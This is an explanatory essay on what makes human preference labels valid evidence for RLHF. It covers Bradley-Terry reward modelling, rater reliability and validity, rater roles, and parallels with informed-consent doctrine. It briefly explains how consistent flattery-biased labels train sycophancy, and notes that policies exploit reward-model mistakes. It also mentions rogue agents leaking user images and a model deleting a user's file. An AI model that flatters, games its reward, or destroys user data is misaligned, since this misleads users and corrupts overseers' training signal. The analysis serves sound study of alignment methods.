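# What Makes a Human Judgment Valid Evidence of Preference for Training AI

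## How human judgments train AI models and what they are taken to show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices, builds a second model that predicts them, and trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Meta soon used it to build assistants.

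RLHF treats each choice as evidence of what someone prefers, and often it is good evidence. But people also pick an answer because it came first, because it flatters them, because they were instructed to, or because the form requires an answer. These choices look the same as any others in the training data. Developers therefore need to know when a judgment is valid evidence of a preference, and whose preference it is. They cannot determine this from statistics alone, because it depends on who made the judgment and under what conditions.

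### From a choice to a score

Before any rater sees the model, the developer trains it to predict text and then fine-tunes it on example answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives three reasons why developers also train on comparisons between answers: good example answers are expensive, qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct answer to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

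The developer has the model write two answers to one prompt and shows both to a rater, a person recruited to judge model answers. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of the model's last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second. Such a judgment is recorded as a label, which here shows only that preference, not whether the rater knew who the president was, liked the caution, or simply assumed the longer answer was better.

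Raters often give more detail than training uses. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes scales on which raters mark how much better one answer is than another. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, then reduced every rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert also points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, so the label looks the same even when both are wrong.

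The reward model is the model that predicts these labels. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. They link rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

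P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal rewards give a choice rate of 50%. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives ln(p/(1 - p)), where p is the rate at which raters choose A. If they pick A 75% of the time, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. At 90% it is ln 9, or about 2.20. The developer fits the model by adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' actual labels. Because the predictions depend only on gaps between rewards, adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, and a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

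Under the formula, reward gaps add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. No set of rewards can fit raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also gives the same reward gap, 1.10, whenever A beats B 75% of the time, whatever the reason. Three quarters of the raters may always prefer A, every rater may lean mildly towards A, or half may firmly prefer A while the other half have no view and choose at random.

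Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This alone tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of this trade-off. It follows that training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp((r_A - r_B)/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, the odds of A triple with τ = 1, rise ninefold with τ = 0.5, and rise 59,049-fold with τ = 0.1. Training can therefore turn a three-to-one split among raters into near certainty in the finished model, and it also amplifies any misreading of what the split meant.

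Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the same doubts about the labels apply.

### Human judgments in 2026

Human labels are now one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check an answer automatically, for instance against a known solution, and reward the model based on the result. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such rewards as cheaper and less subjective than the alternatives, but considers rubrics more useful where an answer deserves partial credit or where safety and the quality of an explanation matter. A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging an answer. An AI judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the scores are combined into a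 single reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. An AI judge can also replace the human rater and choose between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Written principles have also become more important. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long description of the values and behavior the company wants. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority in training. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which human raters used to provide.

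People are still involved, though. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists data from user feedback among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers data that vendors and experienced professionals created, as well as people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

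Cost explains part of the shift from human raters to AI judges. Lambert gives the example of a small contract for human comparisons that costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early data. But using an AI judge still leaves the problem of what a label shows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the preferences in the data then no longer trace back to a sample of people. The labels instead depend on the judge, and so on the people who wrote its principles and the human text from which it learned to interpret them.

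Developers also still rely on human judgment for cases that machines cannot check. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers use when no answer is correct. There is no answer key for which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder, so developers have little to check a label against when it looks odd.

### Preference, reliability and validity

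A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of options, taking into account everything they care about, while a choice is something a person does. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that the two can differ, and Lambert applies the point to RLHF. For example, a rater near the end of a shift who dislikes both answers may choose the left one without having a preference between them.

The case for representing preferences with a single number rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences meet a few conditions, including that the person can compare any two options and never ranks options in a circle, a single utility scale can represent them. Lambert holds that preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions. They drift during labeling, shift with the framing of the question, and have many dimensions that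 the reward model reduces to one.

That is probably too sweeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also criticize current practice in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but they grant that the usual reading of labels works reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. The two answers about the South African president plausibly do. Problems arise mainly with judgments that are ambiguous or involve values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

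Reliability means that a person gives the same answer when asked again. Validity means that the answer shows what the developer takes it to show. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This case is extreme, but milder ones are common. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, 136, or about one in five, had scores that differed by 15 points or more. Scores that vary this much are weak evidence of any preference, so poor reliability limits validity.

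Reliability does not guarantee validity. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A rater who always reads it as informative will label consistently and pass every repeat test, but if the developer wanted emotional support, those labels measure the wrong thing. The developer might discover the mismatch by asking raters what they took the word to mean, but not by repeating the question.

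Ghafouri and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer should find out whether the labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them. This order matters in practice because much of the work on disagreement among raters starts with how to combine labels. A developer might respond to two raters whose values differ by training a model that adapts to each of them, but if the raters disagree because they read "helpful" differently, the remedy is a clearer question.

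### When a label is evidence

A judgment is valid evidence of a preference when a rater is more likely to give it if she has that preference than if she does not. For a label favoring A, the likelihood ratio is the probability that she picks A if she prefers A, divided by the probability that she picks A if she prefers B. Multiplying the prior odds that she prefers A by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the label.

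Suppose a rater picks A 90% of the time when she prefers A and 40% of the time when she prefers B, perhaps because A always appears first on her screen and she sometimes stops reading there. If she picks A, a developer who started at even odds should now think it 2.25 to 1 (0.9/0.4) that she prefers A, or 69%. Her label is evidence, though weaker than it looks. Picking B would be stronger evidence of her preference because it goes against her tendency to pick A. She picks B 60% of the time when she prefers it and only 10% of the time when she prefers A, a ratio of 6 to 1, so the developer's estimate that she prefers B would rise from 50% to 86%.

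Now suppose A flatters the rater, and she picks it 90% of the time whichever answer she prefers on reflection. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even odds that she prefers A stay even, and the label is no evidence of her preference. A thousand more labels of the same kind wouldn't change the odds either, because each multiplies them by 1.

The usual checks would miss this. If her choices on two occasions are independent, they match 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two raters with the same weakness agree just as often. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of 2.20 in favor of the flattering answer, twice the gap for a 75% choice rate, and training then pushes the language model towards flattery. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can therefore result from consistent data. Lambert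 lists it among the biases that pass from labels into models, along with a preference for long answers, certain formatting habits and the outsized effect of an answer's opening words.

Liu and colleagues describe statistical models that adjust for careless raters by giving each rater a reliability number, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A low number moves a rater's predicted choices towards 50%, so her labels count for less. This doesn't correct for a bias that every rater shares, because that bias becomes part of the estimated rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related argument against relying on better noise models alone. They argue that a label with no information about values needs different treatment from one that depends on the question's wording, and that treating both as degrees of noise hides the difference.

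The two rates in the ratio are hard to observe because measuring them requires another way of finding out what the person prefers. A developer can instead change the suspected cause, for example by swapping the order of the answers or removing the flattery, and see whether the choice changes.

### Three roles for a rater

Whose preference a label should reveal depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that developers rarely distinguish.

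A rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. She should then answer as they would, and they can overrule her when she differs from them. A rater may instead provide evidence about something the designers do not already know, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether a community finds an expression offensive. Or raters may hold authority because they are a representative group drawn from the population. Their judgment then gives the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne likens such a group to a small legislature.

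Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels. Coyne recommends roughly the following.

| Role of the rater | Selecting | Instructing | Validating | Aggregating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge | Ask what fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own labels and with other raters | A single yes or no is usually enough |
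| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Ask what is true, given what the rater knows | Compare raters with one another | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Ask what most people would think | Do not expect agreement, or test against designers' labels | Keep the share on each side |
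| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Do not expect agreement, or test against designers' labels | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The columns on validating and aggregating follow from what disagreement means in each role. If raters stand in for the designers, a rater who disagrees has made an error, and the developer can average it away. If they represent a community, the developer wants to measure the spread of opinion, which averaging removes. For facts, Condorcet's jury theorem offers a justification for majority voting. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so pooling raters who lack the relevant knowledge lowers accuracy.

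Agreement among raters is a weaker check than the table suggests, even for facts, because it measures only reliability, the consistency of their judgments. Raters who share a taste for confident prose will agree in favoring a false answer that is stated confidently.

Actual projects mix the roles. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers practiced extension openly, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" and using 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. Yet their instructions told raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne objects that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own view or the public's. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes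 that as evidence, but adds that the researchers diluted the raters' judgments with their own by discussing hard cases in an ongoing chat channel.

A company contradicts itself if it screens raters for agreement with its own staff and then presents them as the voice of the public. Coyne adds a moral worry that the company appears to hand over responsibility while keeping control. Human judgments can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were picked by chance.

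The likelihood ratio applies directly to labels treated as extension or evidence, where the label should track the designers' preference, the fact or the community's view. It needs an adjustment for labels treated as authority, because a vote, unlike a report, cannot be false. The developer still has to know that the label records what the voter decided, which it does not if the voter was under pressure or misread the ballot.

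### The same label, different targets

The strength of a judgment as evidence depends on what it is taken to show. Suppose the rater who chose the Ramaphosa answer picks the answer she likes better 95% of the time. Her choice is then strong evidence of her own taste, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Now suppose the developer wants to know what a user elsewhere prefers, and that user shares the rater's preference in 60% of such pairs. Her label favors the user's preferred answer 59% of the time and the other answer 41% of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.44, even though she is the same rater and just as honest. If the developer instead wants to know which answer correctly names South Africa's president, the strength of her evidence depends on what she knows. A rater who follows South African politics gives strong evidence, but one who judges by length and tone gives no evidence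 (a ratio of 1) when false answers are as long and polite as true ones.

One person's label is little evidence of a community's standard. If 100 people drawn at random from the community judge a song lyric and 70 call it offensive, the developer can estimate that 70% of the community finds it offensive, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The same labels would be a poor guide to whether a particular user minds the lyric.

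Coyne matches roles to targets in this way. Whether a medicine dose is correct requires evidence from people who know, and whether a lyric is offensive requires evidence about the community. Whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy requires authority, since the public has a claim to decide it. He leaves matters of style, such as an excited or a neutral tone, mostly to the designers because, he says, the product is theirs. This last pairing is questionable as an account of evidence, because owning the product may entitle designers to choose the tone but doesn't make their taste a measure of what users like. If a company trains a model on its own taste in style and then describes the result as what people prefer, it has switched targets from its own taste to people's preferences.

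Before asking whether the labels are any good, a developer has to choose what to estimate from them, and statistics cannot determine that choice. Liu and colleagues note that the same comparisons could be used to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, an individual's preference, or a compromise designed to be robust. They treat the choice among these as the central challenge that differences between raters pose for the field.

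Even when the target is settled, a judgment can fail as evidence because of what happened to the person who made it. The doctrine of informed consent supplies three conditions that guard against this, and behavioral economics supplies a fourth. Voluntariness requires that nobody else controls the judgment through coercion or manipulation. Capacity requires that the person can understand, appreciate, reason about and express this particular judgment. Adequate information requires that the person knows and understands the facts that could change the judgment. The fourth condition is that the person already had a preference to report, rather than making one up in response to the question.

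## From valid consent to valid evidence

Informed consent requires doctors and researchers to get a person's agreement before they treat her or experiment on her. Her agreement counts only if she was free, capable and informed when she gave it. These conditions also help to ensure that what people say matches what they want, which is the case for applying them to labels in a training set. It isn't obvious that they should apply, because a label, unlike consent, doesn't give anyone permission to do anything.

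### The doctrine and its justifications

Medicine long had no such rule. One Hippocratic text advised doctors to conceal most things from the patient. In 1947, judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners and set out ten principles for research on people. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* describes this Nuremberg Code as the earliest formal statement of consent in clinical research. Its first principle requires voluntary consent from someone with legal capacity, "free power of choice" and enough knowledge and understanding to make an enlightened decision. In 1957, a California court applied the idea to ordinary treatment in the *Salgo* case, tying informed consent to a full disclosure of facts. After the Tuskegee syphilis study scandal, a US national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report based consent on respect for persons and divided it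 into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

Writers on informed consent usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, lists seven, because he adds the doctor's recommendation and splits consent into a decision and an authorization. Voluntariness and capacity (another word for competence) come from these lists, and adequate information combines disclosure with comprehension. That leaves consent itself, the step at which a person permits something.

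Philosophers disagree about why consent matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reviews seven justifications and finds problems with all of them. One is that consent protects patients, who usually know their own good better than a doctor does and care about it more. On this view, a patient's "yes" is valuable partly because it is evidence of what is good for her. Another is that consent protects autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own plans. A choice serves autonomy only if it expresses those plans. The other five are preventing abuse, maintaining trust, self-ownership, freedom from domination and personal integrity, and they depend much less on whether the choice reveals anything. If a man owns his body, for instance, he can forbid a doctor to touch it even if his reason is foolish. Doctors must also respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a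 blood transfusion even when everyone agrees that refusing will damage her health, so requiring consent does more than help doctors find out what is good for patients.

### Two senses of informed consent

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book, that "informed consent" has two meanings. In the first, informed consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorizes a doctor to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A patient who merely submits to a treatment plan has not authorized it, just as a schoolchild who submits to a spanking has not authorized the spanking.

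In the second meaning, informed consent is whatever a hospital, agency or court accepts as consent under its rules. Faden and Beauchamp call this effective consent. The rules mostly regulate the person who asks for consent, for example by requiring a disclosure, a witness or a one-day wait, because institutions can check these more easily than what a patient understood.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old whose twin sister was born with one kidney and needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol has thought for years about what she would do in this situation, and she agrees to donate after talking with the transplant team and her friends. But her state does not let people consent to surgery until they are 21, so her authorization is autonomous without being effective. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed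 form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the patient who signed it did not.

Many doctors have thought of consent mainly as a disclosure or a form. Beauchamp and Faden's encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* (1995) cites a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant. Only 26% said it involved a patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. On a related question, only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference.

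### Consent as a fair transaction

Many participants in clinical trials don't meet the standard of autonomous authorization. They have the therapeutic misconception, the belief that a trial's doctors choose each patient's treatment for that patient's benefit. The doctors actually follow a fixed protocol and often assign treatments at random. If valid consent requires substantial understanding, these participants have not validly consented and much current research is unethical, a conclusion that few defenders of the standard accept.

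Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, conclude that the standard is wrong and that consent is valid when researchers treat prospective participants fairly while they decide whether to take part. How much participants must understand depends, in their view, on the risks and benefits of the trial. They add that the older standard is unfair to researchers, who cannot tell in advance when a participant's consent will be valid, and to participants, because it can exclude them from trials that would suit them.

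PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a post by the director of a research ethics organization, explains Miller and Wertheimer's view through two trials. The first compares two standard treatments for depression with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain clearly that patients will be randomized, but some still believe the doctor will pick whichever treatment is best for them. Miller and Wertheimer accept these patients' consent, because joining is a good bet for them and turning them away would be disrespectful. The second trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. Here the same mistaken belief hides a real disadvantage, the chance of getting no active treatment, so Miller and Wertheimer reject the consent. The director is not fully persuaded, because she thinks people should always understand that they are research subjects, however low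 the risk.

### The argument for transfer

The argument for applying the conditions of consent to labels has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The conditions for valid consent protect the link between what a person wants and what the person says.
2. A judgment is evidence of a preference only if that link holds.
3. So the defects that spoil consent also spoil a judgment as evidence.

The first premise describes one of several purposes of consent. In *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017) list seven functions of consent, including bringing people's decisions into line with their values. In their example, some patients in a trial have surgery, with a high cure rate but a real risk of death, while others take a drug that has few side effects but cures fewer people. Asking for consent lets each patient work out whether she can accept either treatment.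 Other functions, such as complying with regulations and maintaining public trust, have little to do with the link between consent and evidence. Beauchamp prefers to start from autonomy, but he thinks that matching decisions to values arguably protects it, so the premise has support from both sides of that debate.

The second premise follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose a patient's family threatens to cut her off unless she has an operation, and she signs the consent form. Her signature isn't valid consent. It also isn't evidence that she wants the operation, even if she does, because she would have signed either way.

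A misunderstanding can also undermine both consent and evidence. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, but Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. His "yes" is neither permission for a kiss nor evidence that he wants one. Likewise, if a rater thinks she is supposed to pick the longer answer, her choice is not evidence of which answer she prefers.

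That conclusion is too strong, because a choice can be good evidence of preference even when the consent behind it is defective. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA. A woman offers a guest an ornament because her bullying family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She now genuinely prefers that others get what they want, and endorses that preference on reflection. Pettigrew thinks it is still somewhat wrong for the guest to take the ornament. Yet her offer is excellent evidence of what she prefers, because the pressure shaped the preference itself and not her report of it. Carol's decision is also excellent evidence of what she wants, whatever the age limit in her state. Whether a developer should train a model on preferences with a history like the woman's is a question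 about goals, not evidence.

A defect that stops what people say from reflecting what they want invalidates both consent and evidence of preference. Consent and evidence can also fail for other reasons. Evidence can fail, for example, because a free, capable and well-informed rater may have no preference between two answers, so labels need the fourth condition.

### Which account of consent supports the transfer

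Autonomous authorization supports the argument best. Three of its parts (intention, understanding and freedom from control) concern how a person came to act as she did, and a label can meet or fail each of them. For example, a rater who clicks the wrong button by accident didn't intend the label she gave. The fourth part, authorization, has no counterpart in an ordinary label.

Capacity carries over from consent to evidence slightly differently. Faden and Beauchamp leave capacity, which they call competence, out of their definition of autonomous authorization. They argue that if a patient does in fact understand and authorize a treatment, it doesn't matter whether she would pass a legal or psychiatric test. Institutions use competence to decide whom to ask for consent. By the same reasoning, a rater who fails a screening test may still judge a particular pair of answers well, and her label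 for that pair is then good evidence. But developers can rarely tell which of her labels are good, so they still have reason to screen raters.

Effective consent gives the argument much less support, because a person can satisfy a rule without satisfying the condition behind it. A rater who ticks a box to confirm that she has read the guidelines has complied with a rule, but her label is no better for it if she didn't read them. Faden and Beauchamp do offer a useful way to compare such rules. Other things being equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, excludes fewer of them, and lets through fewer agreements that are not autonomous.

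This test often fails to show which way of screening raters is better. Suppose that out of 1,000 labels, 700 are good ones from raters who understood the question and 300 are bad ones from raters who did not. A lenient quiz keeps 665 good labels and 150 bad ones, so 82% of the remaining labels are good. A strict quiz keeps 490 and 30, which raises the share to 94% but discards 210 good labels. Neither quiz is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how the confused raters behave. If they choose at random, their errors tend to cancel out, and the lenient quiz gives a more precise estimate because it keeps more good labels. If they all choose the longer answer, their errors add up, and the strict quiz is safer.

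The fair-transaction view also gives less support to the transfer from consent to evidence, though Miller and Wertheimer say that people's decisions should be consistent with their preferences and values. In the trial of two standard treatments described earlier, suppose 90% of the patients who would want to join a randomized trial agree to take part. Among those who would not want to, 20% agree if they understand the randomization and 60% agree if they think the doctor will choose for them. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 with understanding and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 without it. Miller and Wertheimer may be right that the consent is valid in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence of preference when patients don't understand the randomization.

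Fairness also determines who is to blame for a misunderstanding, but blame doesn't affect a label's value as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who, through her own neglect, fails to understand a simple, clear explanation. It is hard to blame the doctor. A developer who pays raters well and writes clear instructions may be equally blameless when a rater skips them, but the label is as useless as if the instructions had been bad.

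Ordinary ideas about consent are even further from the standard for evidence. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Sommers found that lay people tend to regard agreement obtained by deception as consent that makes a moral difference, in scenarios including surgery, police searches and taking part in research. If they are right, a deceived person's "yes" can be valid consent but may reveal very little about what she would have wanted had she known the truth.

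### Permission and information

A critic can object that consent and judgment are different kinds of act. *Advance research directives* describes consent as a declarative speech act, which changes the moral relations between people. When a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon may do something that was forbidden before, and a bystander no longer has any duty or right to stop it. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* similarly treats consent as waiving protections for a limited purpose. When a rater says that one poem is better than another, nobody's rights change. The critic therefore thinks that strict conditions make sense for consent to surgery but seem excessive for a remark about a poem.

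The critic is right about authorization, which is why the argument leaves it out. The other conditions for valid consent still matter for labels because they affect accuracy. A doctor worries that he might wrong a patient who misunderstands, whereas a rater's misunderstanding matters to a developer because it could lead him to believe something false.

The objection is also a good reason not to treat labels as permission. Someone who prefers a model's advice about her savings has not thereby agreed to let the model move the money. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 experiment with AI advisors, found that participants favored an advisor that reasoned from their values, even when its recommendation did not match those values. That preference weakened, and more participants opted out, when the researchers asked about giving the same advisors tasks with more autonomy.

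Labels that carry authority are a partial exception. If a representative group decides whether a model may take sides in political controversies, its members do give or withhold permission, so authorization matters again. The members need to know that their answers will settle the question and not only describe their own tastes.

### Degrees of evidence

Consent also has to pass or fail, because a surgeon either operates or does not, whereas evidence comes in degrees. But consent depends on competence, which Faden and Beauchamp describe as a continuum with no natural breaks. Institutions set a cut-off, they say, because they have to sort people into two groups. A developer can often give weaker labels less weight instead of sorting them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend something close to this. They would exclude or downweight labels with no preference behind them, treat preferences that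 raters made up on the spot with caution, and train on genuine ones.

Several weak labels can together provide strong evidence. Six independent labels, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which makes them stronger evidence than a single label with a ratio of 9. A developer who discarded every label with a ratio below 2 would lose all six. Consent does not combine in this way, so if six patients each half understand an operation, their agreement together still does not authorize anyone to perform it.

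Cut-offs for excluding raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from public rating data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who sets a cut-off for convenience may therefore be deciding what the model learns to treat as harmful. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, since consistent raters can share a bias.

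### Refusals

Doctors treat "yes" and "no" differently. If a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct her, medical practice still forbids operating against her will. Researchers likewise let people decline a study without giving reasons or showing that they understood it, as Dickert and colleagues point out. Yet a mistaken "no" is poor evidence of what the patient would want if she knew the facts, so it seems that a statement can be fully binding as a refusal and still fail as evidence.

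This limits the transfer from consent to evidence, but the limit comes from the default against operating, not from refusals being especially reliable. The doctor may not operate without a valid "yes", so anything short of one stops him. Faden and Beauchamp require the same understanding and freedom from control for an informed refusal as for an informed consent. The patient's mistaken "no" doesn't meet that standard, but the doctor must still respect it.

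Training involves both refusals of consent and negative judgments of answers. If a user refuses to let a company train on her conversations, the company should respect that without testing whether she understood the privacy policy. If she gives an answer a thumbs-down, the company has no similar reason to accept her judgment without question. She may have misread the answer, so the company should weigh her rating as it would any other label.

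### Stakes

Many doctors and judges think a patient needs more capacity when more is at stake. An English court said in 1992: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against this idea. In 22, the writers held that the required level of ability should rise with the risk. In another 12, they held that the level should stay fixed but that doctors should be more certain a patient reaches it when the risk is higher. The remaining seven supported neither view.

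The second approach is the better model for labels. The strength of a label as evidence does not depend on the stakes. If a rater is nine times as likely to pick A when she prefers A as when she prefers B, the likelihood ratio is 9 whether the answers are about a birthday poem or a drug overdose. The stakes affect how much evidence the developer should have before acting.

Suppose that training a model to favor A does an amount of good b if people really prefer A, and an amount of harm h if they do not. If p is the probability that they prefer A, training is worthwhile when

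p × b > (1 - p) × h

which means that the odds p/(1 - p) must be greater than h/b. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, anything better than even odds will do. If it would be nine times as large, the developer needs odds above 9 to 1, or a probability above 90%. Starting from even odds, three independent labels with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 are enough, because 2.25³ is about 11.4. If the harm would be 99 times as large, it takes six such labels, which give odds of about 130 to 1.

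The calculation assumes that the labels are independent. If the raters share a misunderstanding, collecting more labels won't correct it, so high stakes are a reason to check the conditions more carefully.

A variable standard in medicine implies that when accepting a treatment is safe and refusing it is dangerous, a patient can be competent to accept but not to refuse. Critics of the standard object most to this asymmetry, and some find it incoherent. Labels don't raise this problem, because a developer can sensibly demand more evidence before training a model to give riskier medical advice than before training it to give safer advice, without concluding that the raters who favored the riskier answers are less competent.

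### Permission to train and evidence of preference

A person's consent to take part, or to have her conversations used, is separate from the validity of her judgments. Her judgments can be valid or invalid whether or not she consented.

| | The judgment is valid evidence | The judgment is not valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid consent** | A rater agrees to the work, understands the question and picks the answer she prefers | A willing, well-treated rater guesses |
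| **No valid consent** | A company takes a user's chat without permission, and the chat contains her angry correction of a real mistake | A company takes a user's chat without permission, and she gave a thumbs-up only to close a pop-up |

A rater can know what the job is, agree to it, get paid, and still guess. The developer has treated her fairly, but her guesses are not evidence of a preference. She need not be lazy or dishonest to guess. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters did not notice when their own recorded preferences had been swapped. Ethical recruitment and good pay are worthwhile in themselves and may lead raters to take more care, but a developer cannot infer from them that the labels are sound.

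The angry user is the opposite case. Suppose she writes that the model has deleted the only copy of her file. If 20% of users complain like this when a model makes such a mistake and 1% do when it doesn't, the complaint is 20 times as likely after a mistake, a higher ratio than for many paid labels. Her message is strong evidence that the model did something she didn't want, but no evidence that she wants the company to train on her conversation. The company isn't entitled to take the conversation just because it is useful.

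Current rules concern permission. Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) explains how to opt out in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether to allow training on their data, with five-year retention for those who agree, and excluded business and API customers. In the European Union, companies may soon have firmer legal grounds for training without consent. On October 21, 2026, member states agreed on a position regarding changes to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI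 on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which many already rely on although its legality is disputed. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The privacy group noyb calls the plan a massive loophole in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026).

Leaving an opt-out setting on is weak evidence even of consent. Suppose 95% of the users who would agree to training leave it on, and so do 75% of those who would refuse, mostly because they have never seen it. The likelihood ratio in favor of consent is then 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3. Critics of "presumed consent" to organ donation similarly call it a fiction when the only sign of agreement is that someone failed to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders can reply that the policy is justified by a guess about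 what most people would say if asked, or by the benefit to others, without claiming that each person has agreed.

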